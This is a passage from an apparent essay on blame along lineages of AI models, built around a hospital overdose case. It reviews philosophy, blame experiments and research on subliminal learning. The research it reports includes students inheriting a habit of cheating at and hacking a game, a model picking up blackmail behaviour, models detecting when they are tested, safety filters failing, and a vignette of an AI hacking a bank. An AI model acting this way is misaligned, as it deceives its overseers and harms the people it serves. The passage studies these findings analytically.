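Probability offers another way out, because Löb's theorem does not apply to probabilistic reasoning. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. They look for conditions under which an agent would trust its own later decisions. In their first result, the agent chooses a complete plan for every situation at the start. This ignores the Vingean principle, since it leaves no later decision to trust. In the second, the agent decides one situation at a time, but the proof assumes that its decisions already fit together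 well. Demski and colleagues call this "a bold and unjustifiable assumption" and then try weaker ones. They present all their results as sketches. Fallenstein and Soares note that an earlier system based on probabilities fell into the procrastination paradox in almost the same way as systems based on proofs.

### What this leaves out about trained models

Model 1 is a trained network that can act without first finding a valid proof, so it has no T3. MIRI accepts that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares defend the simplification because they expect self-improving systems to use logic when they need very high confidence in a claim about a successor's code, and because they think similar problems will arise in systems that do not use proofs.

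The second claim is plausible for the procrastination paradox, which requires only trust in later decisions, but less plausible for the loss of a level at each generation. That loss comes from how the theories are stacked, and nothing in a trained network corresponds to the stack. The Löbian obstacle is therefore poor evidence that the company had less reason to trust Model 4 than Model 2.

In another respect, trained models are harder to approve than the formal ones. The formal builder begins by reading its successor's code and proving that the successor acts only on valid proofs. Nobody can prove this from a network's weights, so the company would fail at this first step, before Löb's theorem became relevant.

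The company can test the model, and people reasonably trust many things that nobody has proved safe. Tests can still miss a fault if the model later faces situations the testers did not foresee, or if it can detect when it is being tested. Reading the training text may not help either, because a model can pick up a preference from text that shows no sign of it.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period, not full certification. This is closer to what an approver can offer, but small risks can still add up. A 1 per cent chance of an unnoticed serious fault at each handover becomes about a 39 per cent chance of at least one over 50 handovers. People can renew this trust, unlike the levels in the stack of theories, by testing the latest model again or reading its grading rule.

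### Ignorance that is somebody's fault

People who act in ignorance, like John when he pressed the treadmill button, have an excuse only if they are not to blame for their ignorance. Holly Smith's article *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) gives the example of a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes with too much oxygen. The doctor does not know that this much oxygen is dangerous, but would have known after reading a recent medical journal. Smith calls the failure to read the journal a benighting act, because it left the doctor ignorant of the danger, and the treatment that followed an unwitting act.

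Philosophers disagree about whether the doctor is to blame for the baby's injury or only for neglecting the journal. Another doctor might neglect the same journal and never treat a premature baby, and it can seem unfair to let luck decide which of them is more to blame. But doctors read medical journals to avoid injuring patients. If neglecting the journals never made a doctor blameworthy for an injury, doctors could avoid blame for injuries by staying ignorant.

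The approvers have a weaker excuse than Smith's doctor because they knew there was something they had not read, while the doctor may never have thought about oxygen.

In a lineage, one person may commit the benighting act and another the unwitting act. Whoever designed the approval process left the grading rule out of the summary, so later staff did not know about it. An approver who joined the company before Model 4's training, and whom nobody had told about the rules, would have a fairly good excuse. The designer never approved a run, but it would be odd if both escaped blame because one caused the ignorance and the other acted on it. The designer seems the better person to blame, since staff were bound to rely on the summary.

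Gideon Rosen holds the strict view that the approvers are to blame only if they knew at some point that they were doing wrong. On this view, an engineer who believed someone ought to read the rule but skipped doing so to meet a deadline would be to blame, while staff who sincerely thought the test scores were enough would not. Outsiders may never find out which happened.

Somebody could have avoided all the ignorance described so far. But the originators could not have learned exactly what Model 4 would say to each doctor, however much they read, and they are not at fault for not knowing it.

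### How much the originators had to foresee

Tracing has a problem when many years separate a choice from its consequences. Manuel Vargas gives the example of Jeff in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005). At 15, Jeff decides to become a jerk because he thinks it will make him popular with girls. He succeeds. Many years later, as a manager, he lays off some employees so rudely that most people would blame him, but by now he behaves like this without thinking. Tracing would base his responsibility on the choice he made at 15. But he could hardly have foreseen then that he would lay people off. Vargas concludes that tracing cannot explain many of the cases in which we hold people responsible.

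John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply that Jeff could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat somebody badly, and that this is enough even if he did not foresee the layoffs.

As with the approvers, the answer for the originators depends on how specifically they had to foresee the harm. They could not have foreseen that Model 4 would recommend these doses to this hospital. They might have foreseen bad medical advice if they expected anyone to use the later models in medicine. They could certainly have foreseen that an unread grading rule might teach a model a bad habit, and that the model might pass it on. They could also have foreseen, at the broadest level, that new technology sometimes hurts people.

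The last description is too broad to be useful, because it also applies to the company that supplied the electricity. The first is too narrow, because hardly anyone foresees a particular accident in that much detail. A reasonable way to choose between them is to ask what the originators needed to know to have a reason to take the precaution that would have prevented the harm. That precaution was to have somebody read the rule, and the risk of a bad habit spreading was reason enough to do so, even if the originators never thought of hospitals.

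This answers Vargas's objection as it applies to the fault in the hospital case. What the models are used for still affects how much care the originators owed. A rule for training models that suggest recipes needs less checking than one for models that might advise doctors. If the originators had no reason to expect medical use, they may be less to blame, though they should still have had someone read the rule.

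The answer would be different if Model 3 had introduced the preference, because reading Model 1's rule would then have prevented nothing. The originators could be at fault only for something more general, such as setting up a lineage in which nobody would look for faults that later builders introduced. That risk was foreseeable too, but the staff who approved Model 4 were much better placed to deal with it.

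### Starting a lineage one expects not to understand

Originators who accept the Vingean principle know that they cannot predict later generations in detail, whereas Jeff did not realise at 15 that he was losing the ability to foresee how he would behave. Someone might argue that this knowledge makes the originators more responsible, because they knowingly started something they would not understand. That argument would support Calderonio's inclination to hold a person responsible for starting a long process whose results they know to be unpredictable.

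As it stands, the argument would also fault Deep Blue's programmers, who could not predict its moves but did nothing wrong. The originators' decision is worse if they have no good general reason to trust the later generations and do not expect anyone else to have one either. Each further generation they plan then adds to the risk they are taking, whereas in Chockler and Halpern's measure, each handover that might remove a known fault lowered their blame.

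Holding the originators more responsible does not necessarily make later approvers less responsible, because an approver who realises that nobody understands Model 4 can still refuse to train it. The originators' share matters most when later approval is a formality.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) worries that if people only approve the steps of recursive self-improvement, the repeated process that Zittrain described, they may lose track of what is happening but continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail who sees that a computer has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, staff would find it even harder to overrule a system far more capable than they are.

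In a November 2026 article, Conitzer mainly argues that nobody has a clear framework for thinking about how recursive self-improvement would turn out. In October, at an event run by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, he joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to proceed with it. Suggestions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to making sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. He thinks the members disagreed so widely because they were imagining different outcomes.

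He describes three levels of outcome, besides the possibility that the process fizzles out. The AI might be a much stronger version of today's systems that still works mostly through computers. It might act directly in the physical world, for example by running factories full of robots, while still reasoning in terms that people can follow. Or it might think in ways that people cannot understand at all, in which case they could not understand the choices well enough to give useful views on them.

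The lack of a framework may excuse originators for failing to foresee a particular disaster, since people cannot foresee outcomes that nobody knows how to think about. But it gives them no reason to expect a good result, and Conitzer also says that nobody can claim the process is safe as long as we do not understand the risks. At his third level, later approvers could not make an informed choice, so tracing would lead back to the people who started the process. The hospital case is far from that level, because doctors already know that a child's dose depends on weight, and a person could have read the rule.

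The originators could promise to watch for warning signs and stop in time, but the signs might come late. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models the point at which AI's help with AI research becomes self-reinforcing. The model uses the ratio of how much each improvement speeds up later research to how quickly further progress gets harder. When the ratio is above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. Just above 1, they compound so slowly that the change may look like ordinary progress. Several companies can also cross the threshold together by learning from one another, even if none would have crossed it alone. A company that watched only its own models could miss this. Burtsev models capability growth and does not discuss inherited faults, but his result makes it harder to defend starting first and deciding about safety later.

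A company might also say that a rival would have started a lineage anyway. Conitzer examines this with a two-player game where starting is worth 1 to whoever does it and causes expected damage r to both. If the damage from each start adds up and r is 3/4, each player does better by starting, whatever the other does. But if both start, each gets −1/2, compared with 0 if neither does. If r is 3/2, starting is a bad choice even for a purely selfish player.

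The excuse is stronger when a second lineage adds no risk. Conitzer imagines two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one of them lights candles, the other might as well too, because the house will burn down anyway if the walls are flammable. With r at 3/2, a player whose rival has started gets −1/2 by joining in and −3/2 by holding back. Both would still be better off if neither had started, and Conitzer thinks they should be able to agree on that.

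The originators in the hospital case cannot use this excuse, because any harm a rival caused would have added to theirs. If a rival had also trained its models on unread rules, it would have endangered its own customers' patients, and the children in this hospital would still have received the wrong doses from Model 4.

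## Experiments on how people assign blame along a chain

A jury hearing the families' case would probably judge the originators by ordinary ideas about blame. Psychologists have measured some of these ideas. In a typical experiment, participants read a short story in which several parties contribute to a harm, then rate how much each party caused it or deserves blame. Different groups read different versions, so the researchers can see which details change the ratings.

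### Longer chains and foresight

*A Causal Proximity Effect in Moral Judgment*, by Engelmann and Waldmann, reports three experiments with 1,302 participants in total. They varied the number of steps between an action and a harm, and how reliably each step led to the next. People judged more leniently when the chain was longer or its links were weaker, but the effect was small once Engelmann and Waldmann controlled for other differences that earlier studies had mixed up with chain length. Knowing that a causal link existed at all had a substantial effect on people's judgements.

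Engelmann (2022), in *The role of causal representations in moral judgment*, explains the leniency in two steps. People tend to think an action is less strongly connected to a harm when it leads there through a chain than when it does so directly. They then infer that the person who acted was less able to foresee the harm, so they judge that person more leniently.

If this explanation is right, most people treat distance as a clue to what someone could have known, not as an excuse in itself. A long lineage would reduce the originators' blame only to the extent that people thought it made the danger harder to foresee. Participants who learned that each model copied the fault almost perfectly should be less lenient than participants who had to guess how closely it was copied.

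### The person who orders a harm and the person who does it

In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024) studied chains where one person tells another to do harm. In their story, loosely based on a real case, Adam meets Ben and gives him detailed instructions for attacking a woman called Veronica. Ben attacks her in her home, and she dies. At the trial, Ben says he would not have done it without Adam's instructions, and Adam says Ben's actions were the main cause of her death.

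Ninety participants could give each man any score from 0 to 100. On average, they gave Ben 91.0 for blame and Adam 83.4. They also gave Ben higher scores for causing the death and for how much punishment he deserved. The two blame scores add up to about 174, so participants did not divide a fixed amount of blame between the men. They also answered the questions with the two scores required to total 100. When the researchers converted both sets of answers to shares and averaged them, Ben received about 54 per cent of the blame.

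A second experiment, with 99 participants, added a later cause. One group read that Veronica survived the attack with a permanently damaged leg and later died when the injury made her fall down a flight of stairs. This group rated both men as less of a cause of her death and less deserving of punishment. Blame did not fall by a statistically significant amount, and both men's average ratings stayed above 75.

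*Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* (Cheung, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) repeated this experiment with 256 participants and three different stories. Again, the later cause lowered the ratings for causing the harm and deserving punishment, but did not significantly lower blame. The abstract says that blame also fell, but the reported results do not support this.

In the hospital case, the later models, the hospital and the doctors all come between the originators and the overdoses. If people reason about this case as they did about the stairs, they may see the originators as less of a cause but blame them nearly as much. The comparison is loose, because a fall is an accident, while Model 2 produced another model.

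The 2024 paper also tested something like an intervening act. Adam told Ben either to kill or only to "rough up" Veronica, and Ben then killed her either on purpose or by accident. The 136 participants gave Adam an average blame rating of 91.9 when he had ordered the killing and 85.2 when he had ordered the beating. The researchers found no evidence that Ben's intention affected how people compared the two men, but the experiment was too small to detect a slight effect.

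When Adam ordered a beating and Ben decided by himself to commit murder, participants still blamed Adam heavily for the death, though they were a little more lenient because he had intended less harm. Anyone who expects a later free choice to cut off earlier responsibility would find this result hard to explain, because the murder looks like Ben's own project.

A further experiment in the 2026 paper, with 384 participants, combined both changes. Once the stories stated what each man intended, adding a later cause no longer had a significant effect on ratings of cause, blame or punishment, though it still made the harm seem less foreseeable. Cheung and colleagues suggest that participants may have paid more attention to the men's mental states than to how directly they had caused the harm. This fits Engelmann's explanation, because people who already know what someone intended have less need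 to infer foresight from distance.

The same participants gave Veronica's death, or the equivalent harm in the other stories, a 22.6 per cent chance of happening without Ben and a 14.8 per cent chance without Adam. Without Ben, Adam could probably have hired somebody else. Yet they rated Ben as more of a cause than Adam. The more likely they thought Adam was to find a replacement, the more they blamed Adam. If Model 1 had been unavailable, the company would presumably have asked another model to write the grading rule. People might well hold this against the company, because it suggests that its way of working would have produced an unread rule whichever model wrote it.

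Ben knew what Adam wanted from him, whereas Model 2 is more like Ernie, whose maker, Diana, arranged for him to have certain values. Cheung and colleagues mention earlier experiments on people who act unknowingly or under constraints that someone else created. In one of these, a 2015 study, Phillips and Shaw concluded that a third party's intentions alter moral judgements by changing how people reason about causes. The originators never intended the overdoses, so people might shift blame to them less readily than to Diana, who planned everything Ernie did.

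### Who started it and who broke a rule

*Who Is to Blame When Spreading Behavior Cascades Into Harm?* (2026) describes four experiments, with 1,777 participants in total, on behaviour that spreads from one person to another. Participants traced a harm back to the person who started the sequence and blamed that person for it, up to two degrees of separation (the distance between someone and a friend of a friend). They blamed that person more when the behaviour branched out and had worse consequences.

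The hospital lineage has more steps than that, so people might not trace the overdoses back to the company's decision about Model 1. The finding about branching counts more clearly against the originators. A preference that reaches every later model can harm patients in many hospitals, and people may blame the originators more because the harm spread so widely.

Who did something wrong also affects whether people focus on the earlier or the later party. For *The good, the bad, and the timely*, Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014) recruited 2,022 people online and gave each of them one of 18 versions of a story about two coworkers, Alice and Zoe. Nobody in the story knows that their company's central computer sends an empty email to a nonexistent address when two people are logged in at once. Most participants then chose whether Alice, Zoe, both or neither had caused the email. The others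 rated how much praise or blame each woman deserved.

When the women logged in at the same moment, 81.5 per cent of participants said that both had caused the email. When one logged in half an hour after the other, only 39.5 per cent said both, and 43.9 per cent named only the woman who logged in second. In another version, company policy allowed only Alice to log in that morning, but Zoe broke the policy and logged in before her. In that case, 62.7 per cent named Zoe as the cause and only 14.7 per cent named Alice. Zoe's violation almost eliminated the usual tendency to name whoever acted last.

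This suggests that people would not overlook careless originators just because careful staff took over later. But Alice and Zoe acted independently, whereas each builder in a lineage shapes the next. The policy also had nothing to do with emails, so it is unclear why breaking it should make Zoe more of a cause. The psychologist Mark Alicke has proposed that people who want to blame someone exaggerate that person's causal role to justify the blame. If that happened here, the answers reflect whom people wanted to blame more than how they understood the computer.

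Reuter and colleagues also found an effect resembling the disappearance of responsibility. In one version, the two women broke no rule, but their logging in together deleted emails containing important customer information. Here 43.2 per cent of participants said that neither woman had caused the deletion, compared with 11.1 per cent when the result was a harmless empty email. Many people might react the same way to a lineage where everyone took proper care but harm still occurred. The hospital case is different because staff approved three training runs without reading the grading rule.

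Blame can also be diluted in a different way when several people do the same thing together, as when a panel approves a single run. In *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations*, Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues (2022) gave 1,002 participants stories about deaths and near misses. In one, Stacey sees that a climbing harness is faulty, straps her friend Kate into it and asks her to climb first, and Kate falls to her death. In the group version, Stacey and two other friends do this together. Participants assigned less punishment to an individual who acted as part of a group, whether the death was deliberate or accidental.

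Participants did not punish group members less than people acting alone when an attempt to kill someone failed. Two further experiments, with 752 and 479 participants, found a much smaller reduction in punishment for disgusting acts without a victim, such as a group eating a dead person's flesh. Keshmirian and colleagues conclude that people punish group members less because each seems less of a cause of the harm. An approver on a panel of three might therefore be punished less. It is less clear that the originators would be, because they decided before any later approvers were involved.

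### When an AI carries out the harm

All the people in these stories could have refused to take part. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) put an AI system in the chain instead, in five studies with British and American participants. In their basic story, a man asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly". The AI considers various ways and decides to hack into hundreds of accounts at a bank, which costs the bank and its clients millions of dollars. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the losses, deserved blame and could have foreseen what would happen. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without each party.

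In the first study, 50 participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78.4 and Brown 45.0. They also rated the AI higher for causing the losses and for foresight. When participants explained their ratings in their own words, they mentioned intention or foresight more often than rule-breaking.

The second study divided about 160 participants into three groups. One group read that Brown had ordered the AI to hack the bank, and they rated his blame at 86.8 and the AI's at 47.5. Another group read that Brown had asked only for money and the AI had decided on its own to hack the bank, and they rated Brown at 49.7 and the AI at 73.8. The third group read that Brown had only told the AI he hoped to raise money for a political campaign, and that the AI had hacked the bank because it concluded that wealth would increase its own influence. Their ratings were almost the same as the second group's,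 at 49.4 for Brown and 73.2 for the AI.

When Brown ordered the hacking, participants blamed him more than the AI that did it, whereas they blamed Ben more than Adam. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free than a human to depart from its instructions. The two sets of experiments involved different crimes, but this explanation is plausible. It would affect how people see intermediate models in a lineage, because a model that passes on a preference because its training rewarded that preference looks much like an AI that follows orders.

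However, the originators never ordered a harmful rule. They asked for a grading rule and left its contents to Model 1, so their position also resembles Brown's when he asked for money and left the method to the AI. Brown received much less blame in that version. But he was an ordinary user with no reason to expect a crime, while the originators were developers whose job was to check what they used in training.

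For the third study, Carro and Lagnado recruited 160 people and reversed the roles. When the AI told Brown to hack the bank and he did it, participants rated his blame at 87.1 and the AI's at 57.3. When the AI only told him to make money and he chose to hack the bank, they rated his blame at 93.9 and the AI's at 25.9. A human who chose the crime was blamed more than an AI that made the same choice (93.9 versus 73.8).

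If people judge builders in the same way, a company that replaces a human builder with a model would reduce the blame people assign to that generation, but not remove it. The company might receive some of the missing blame for making the replacement. The third study cannot test this because its story had no company.

### Adding a developer and dividing the AI

The fourth study included the developer of the AI, whose position is closest to that of the originators. In one version, Brown orders the hacking. The developer's tests had shown that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but the developer released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the other version, the AI chooses to hack the bank after Brown asks for money and goes out for groceries. The developer had not tested the AI properly, and experts say proper tests could have revealed the problem.

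The fifth study removed the developer and described the AI as two components. A language model interpreted Brown's request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool" (software that can take actions) carried them out. The table gives the average blame ratings from these two studies and the second study.

| Story | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hacking | 86.8 | 47.5 | – |
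| Brown orders it, developer added | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| Brown orders it, AI divided | 92.9 | 48.1 (language model), 49.7 (tool) | – |
| AI chooses the hacking | 49.7 | 73.8 | – |
| AI chooses it, developer added | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |
| AI chooses it, AI divided | 28.2 | 69.9 (language model), 79.3 (tool) | – |

When the AI chose to hack the bank, the developer received the most blame, despite having done nothing since releasing the AI. Having neglected to test it, the developer evidently did not escape blame by being further from the harm.

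Participants thought the developer who had seen the test results could foresee more than the one who had not tested properly, with average foresight ratings of 80.8 and 61.7, but they did not blame the two significantly differently. They seem to have considered failing to test properly about as bad as seeing the results and carrying on. People who think this way would probably have little sympathy for the originators, who could have read a rule but did not. Brown also behaved differently in the two versions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of what the developer knew.

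People blamed Brown less when the story included a developer, with an average rating of 36.4 compared with 49.7. Their blame of the AI did not fall significantly. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding another human to the chain affects only how people judge the other humans. Their evidence for this contrast is fairly weak, because the AI's average also fell by about five points, and they found no significant difference between the effects on Brown's blame and the AI's.

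The sum of the average blame ratings rose from about 124 to 187 when the developer was added to the story. Brown's share shrank while the total grew, so people's judgements of blame can show both dilution and accumulation. However, the study added an earlier wrongdoer and measured the effect on a later party's blame. The originators need to know whether an early party's blame falls when more parties come after it.

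The fifth study is closer to that question, because it put an extra step between Brown's request and the crime. When the AI chose to hack the bank, Brown's average blame was 28.2 if the AI was divided into two components and 49.7 if it was a single system. His average rating for causing the losses was also about half as high with two components. If every additional model reduced blame by this much, whoever started the chain would receive little after a few generations.

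The two figures are weak evidence for that conclusion because they come from separate groups of participants, who were not randomly assigned to the two studies. Those in the fifth study were older, with an average age of 45 compared with 38. The story in the second study also ended with a paragraph about Brown's political campaign, which the fifth study left out. The first study left it out too, and Brown's blame rating there was 45.0, so the missing paragraph probably explains only a small part of the difference.

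Dividing the AI did not lower Brown's blame when he had ordered the hacking. An extra step therefore seems to reduce blame for someone who made an innocent request, but not for someone who asked for the harm. The originators fall between these two because they were careless but wanted no harm. The fifth study did not include a careless person at the start of the chain.

Carro and Lagnado suggest two explanations for the drop in Brown's blame. Participants may have spread causal responsibility across the language model and the tool, and so seen Brown as less of a cause. The paper also relates the drop to earlier findings that people hold each party less responsible when several causes were each enough to produce an outcome. That explanation fits the story less well, because the tool carried out what the language model had planned and the losses seem to have required both.

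The paper also reports that dividing the AI lowered its rating for causing the losses from 79.5 to 68.7. But 68.7 is the average for the language model alone. The average across both components is about 73.5, so the fall was smaller than reported.

The blame ratings for Brown and the two components add up to about 177, compared with about 124 for Brown and the undivided AI. The AI did the same things in both stories, but splitting it into components raised the total. A growing total is therefore poor evidence that a lineage contains more responsibility, unless each added party did something of its own.

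### From ratings to responsibility

Carro and Lagnado say their results run counter to the idea of a responsibility gap, because participants still held humans causally responsible even when an AI played the leading part. But Matthias's argument was about fairness, so he could accept every rating and reply that the participants were being unfair. To answer him, someone would have to show that the developer or the user had enough control and knowledge to be held responsible fairly.

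The high ratings for the AI do not show that it is a moral agent either. A participant who gives it 74 for blame may believe it deserves resentment, or may only mean it was the part of the system that went wrong. Someone who doubts that machines can be morally responsible could still accept the second meaning.

Some ratings are hard to defend as moral judgements. Participants gave Brown an average blame rating of 49.4 when all he had done was tell an AI about his plans. Perhaps they thought he should have been more careful, or chose a number near the middle because they were unsure. Redescribing the AI as two components may have changed his rating by 20 points, although he did nothing different and his responsibility should not depend on how many parts the AI is described as having.

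Ordinary judgements can also conflict with the law. Cheung and colleagues point out that British and American criminal law does not treat a hired killer as more blameworthy than the hirer, and often treats the hirer as more culpable. Their participants consistently blamed the killer more. A larger survey would show how common that opinion is, but not whether the participants or the law had the better view.

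These opinions can still affect who pays. Cheung and colleagues cite a British judgment, *Stapley v Gypsum Mines*, which held that courts should decide causation as a reasonable and properly instructed jury would, without relying on a scientific theory. A company facing such a jury might describe its lineage as four separate systems that each made their own choices. The families' lawyers would do better to present it as a single product the company kept revising. Both descriptions could be accurate, but the fifth study suggests that the choice between them might matter.

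These experiments also don't show what people would do with real money or a real defendant. Carro and Lagnado acknowledge that ratings of invented cases may not match how people behave. Someone who rates a developer's blame at 82 out of 100 may hesitate to find an actual company liable after hearing evidence from both sides.

None of these experiments varied how many AI systems had built one another. A direct test could use the hospital case and randomly assign participants to read that either Model 2 or Model 4 harmed the children. The unread rule, the injuries and what the originators knew would stay the same. If the leniency comes from assumptions about foresight, as Engelmann's explanation implies, it should mostly disappear once the story states what the originators could foresee. If the originators still received much less blame in the longer version, people would be treating the number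 of generations as an excuse in itself. The experiment would also need versions with and without human approval of each run, to separate the effect of additional models from the effect of additional people.

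## Experiments on what one model passes to the next

According to Engelmann, people excuse a distant cause partly because they infer that nobody could have foreseen its effects. With AI systems, researchers can check this inference by training one model on another's output and measuring what the second model picks up. The results bear on two defences the originators might offer: that their choices no longer shaped Model 4, and that if they did, nobody could have known.

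### A preference carried by numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) that a model can acquire a trait from training data that appear unrelated to it. In the main experiment, one model, the teacher, is instructed to love a certain animal, such as the owl. Researchers ask it to continue short lists of random numbers and discard any answer that contains anything but numbers. They then train a second model, the student, on the remaining answers. The student starts as a copy of the same model but never sees the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, it tends to name the owl more often than a student trained on numbers from a copy without the instruction.

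Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. Each teacher wrote 30,000 answers, and each student trained on 10,000 of those that passed the filter. The effect appeared again for animals and was larger for politicians. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, mentioned Trump in about 0.06 per cent of its answers after training on ordinary numbers, and in about 78 per cent after training on numbers from a teacher instructed to favour him.

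Cloud's team also used teachers that gave malicious-seeming answers. According to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, students trained on their numbers gave more unethical and dangerous answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects that the filters missed other meaningful references. Cloud replies that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at identifying which trait they go with. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.50. The numbers must contain some pattern for the student to learn from, but a reader would not notice it.

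In Cloud's experiments, the transfer worked only when the teacher and student had very similar underlying models, such as two versions of one base model. A theorem in the original paper helps explain why. According to the summary in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), if a student starts with the same weights as its teacher, one small enough step of imitation, on any data, cannot move it away from the teacher as measured by the teacher's training goal.

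The reasoning is short if the teacher, too, is only one small training step from the shared start. Call the teacher's change in weights d, and let J be the table of how each output on the number task responds to each weight. Training the student reduces the gap between its outputs and the teacher's, which starts at roughly Jd. If squared error measures the gap, the student's first step is in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between that step and d is |Jd|², which can't be negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or not at all. This holds whatever the data is about. However, the theorem covers only very small steps and doesn't specify how far the student moves, so it can't be used to predict how strongly a trait will pass.

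This kind of inheritance strengthens the originators' causal link to later models but makes its effects harder for them to foresee. In the hospital case, the preference for definite doses passed through a rule that a person could have read. Suppose instead that Model 1 already had the preference and passed it on through the training text it wrote. Then correcting the rule might not have been enough, and staff who had read every page of the text would have had a good excuse for missing the fault.

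That excuse has been weaker since July 2025. A company that trains one copy of a model on another's output should now know that unseen traits may be passed on, even if it cannot say which ones. It also has some control over this, because it can start the successor from a different base model without first identifying the trait.

### Where the transfer fails, and where filtering fails

The effect is less dependable than the Trump figures suggest. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost none in Ministral, a European model, and some Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher favoured. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a training method that freezes a model's weights and learns a small correction to them. In the paper's experiments, the effect vanished when training adjusted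 all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. One student named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of its answers under the system prompt used in its training, but in 12.9 per cent without a system prompt.

Others dispute that low-rank training is essential. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer without it, using teachers whose internal activity the researchers had altered directly. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, agree that transfer is usually absent when all the weights can change freely, but they produced strong transfer by adding penalties that limit how much the model changes. A developer might well add such a penalty as a precaution.

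Models can pass on more than simple preferences this way. In one experiment in *Beyond Owls* (2026), students trained on data containing only numbers picked up a tendency to cheat at a game and tried to hack it in 58.3 per cent of attempts. Results are less consistent with ordinary sentences. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested faithful paraphrases by a teacher with a favourite animal, and only two of five preferences passed strongly.

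Investigators therefore couldn't assume that Model 4 got a preference from Model 1 just because both had it. They would need to know how the company had trained each model, and ideally to retrain one without the suspected source.

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports a similar test on much larger models. The team trained Gemini 3 Flash on answers to 10,000 prompts, varying which model had written the answers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, Flash picked up its tendencies to express doubt that the year was 2026 and to resort to blackmail in a contrived test. When other models answered the same prompts, Flash mostly did not pick up these tendencies.

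The team then looked at the 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with another model's removed the confusion about dates, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect, and Google DeepMind still does not know which data were responsible. The two Gemini models began training from different weights, which Google DeepMind counts as evidence against subliminal learning as the cause. This also means that starting from a different base model does not stop every inherited habit.

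In this experiment, the company's control came from choosing the teacher. Deleting the visible examples achieved little, though a careful company might think it sufficient. The result was easier to foresee than with the numbers, because the habits showed up in tests of the teacher and the student's scores tended to follow the teacher's. If Model 1 had named doses without asking for a weight, a test of Model 1 would have shown the company that Model 2 might do the same.

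### When the original data fade

The first well-known experiments on longer chains found that early influence was lost. Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models deteriorate, an effect they called model collapse. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) explains that the rare parts of the original data disappear first, and later generations no longer reflect the real data.

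The simplest mathematical version uses a bell curve. Each generation estimates the curve's centre and spread from a sample drawn from the previous generation's curve. Samples tend to miss extreme values, so the estimated spread tends to shrink. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) notes that the spread eventually reaches zero, leaving a single point.

The same thing can happen to a rare topic. Suppose one in every 1,000 medical texts explains how to adjust a dose to a child's weight, and each model writes 1,000 texts for the next, keeping the same proportions on average. Each batch then has about a 37 per cent chance of containing no such text, and once the topic is gone, no later model can learn it from the texts passed down. A lineage could end up giving children adult doses this way even if every grading rule was sound.

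Later work found fairly simple ways to prevent collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse no longer occurs if each generation trains on the original data together with all the model-written data so far. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites research in which adding new real data at every round also prevented it. Both methods have limits. Seddik and colleagues calculate the amount of synthetic data beyond which mixing it with real data no longer helps, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on the accumulated mixture can do worse than one trained only on real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* also cites a theoretical result in which collapse persists despite mixing.

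The harm in this version comes from the decision to train on model output alone, so collapse does less to excuse the originators than it first seems to, even though the data they chose have less and less effect on later models. Whoever made that decision could have kept the original texts, and would find it hard to plead ignorance, because the danger has been public knowledge for years and the groups most at risk are predictable. Children are a minority of patients, so a company should expect texts about them to be among the first it loses.

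### Ten generations of owls

Vo and colleagues passed a hidden trait through many more generations of models than Cloud had. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then filtered out every answer containing words and trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. That model generated the numbers for training the next, and so on for ten generations, with only the first teacher trained on any text about owls.

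The researchers ran three such lineages and asked each model to choose an animal, using 20 prompts three times each. The teachers mentioned owls in every answer. Across the three lineages, the first generation of students mentioned owls in 55.6 per cent of answers, and the tenth did so in 21.1 per cent. The unmodified original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

These figures measure how often a trait appears, so they are not directly comparable with the invented 0.8 chance of surviving each handover used earlier. Almost half the effect disappeared at the first handover. Each later generation kept about 90 per cent of the previous one's rate on average, and the losses became smaller over time. An originator who assumed that every handover would lose as much as the first would badly underestimate what reached the tenth model.

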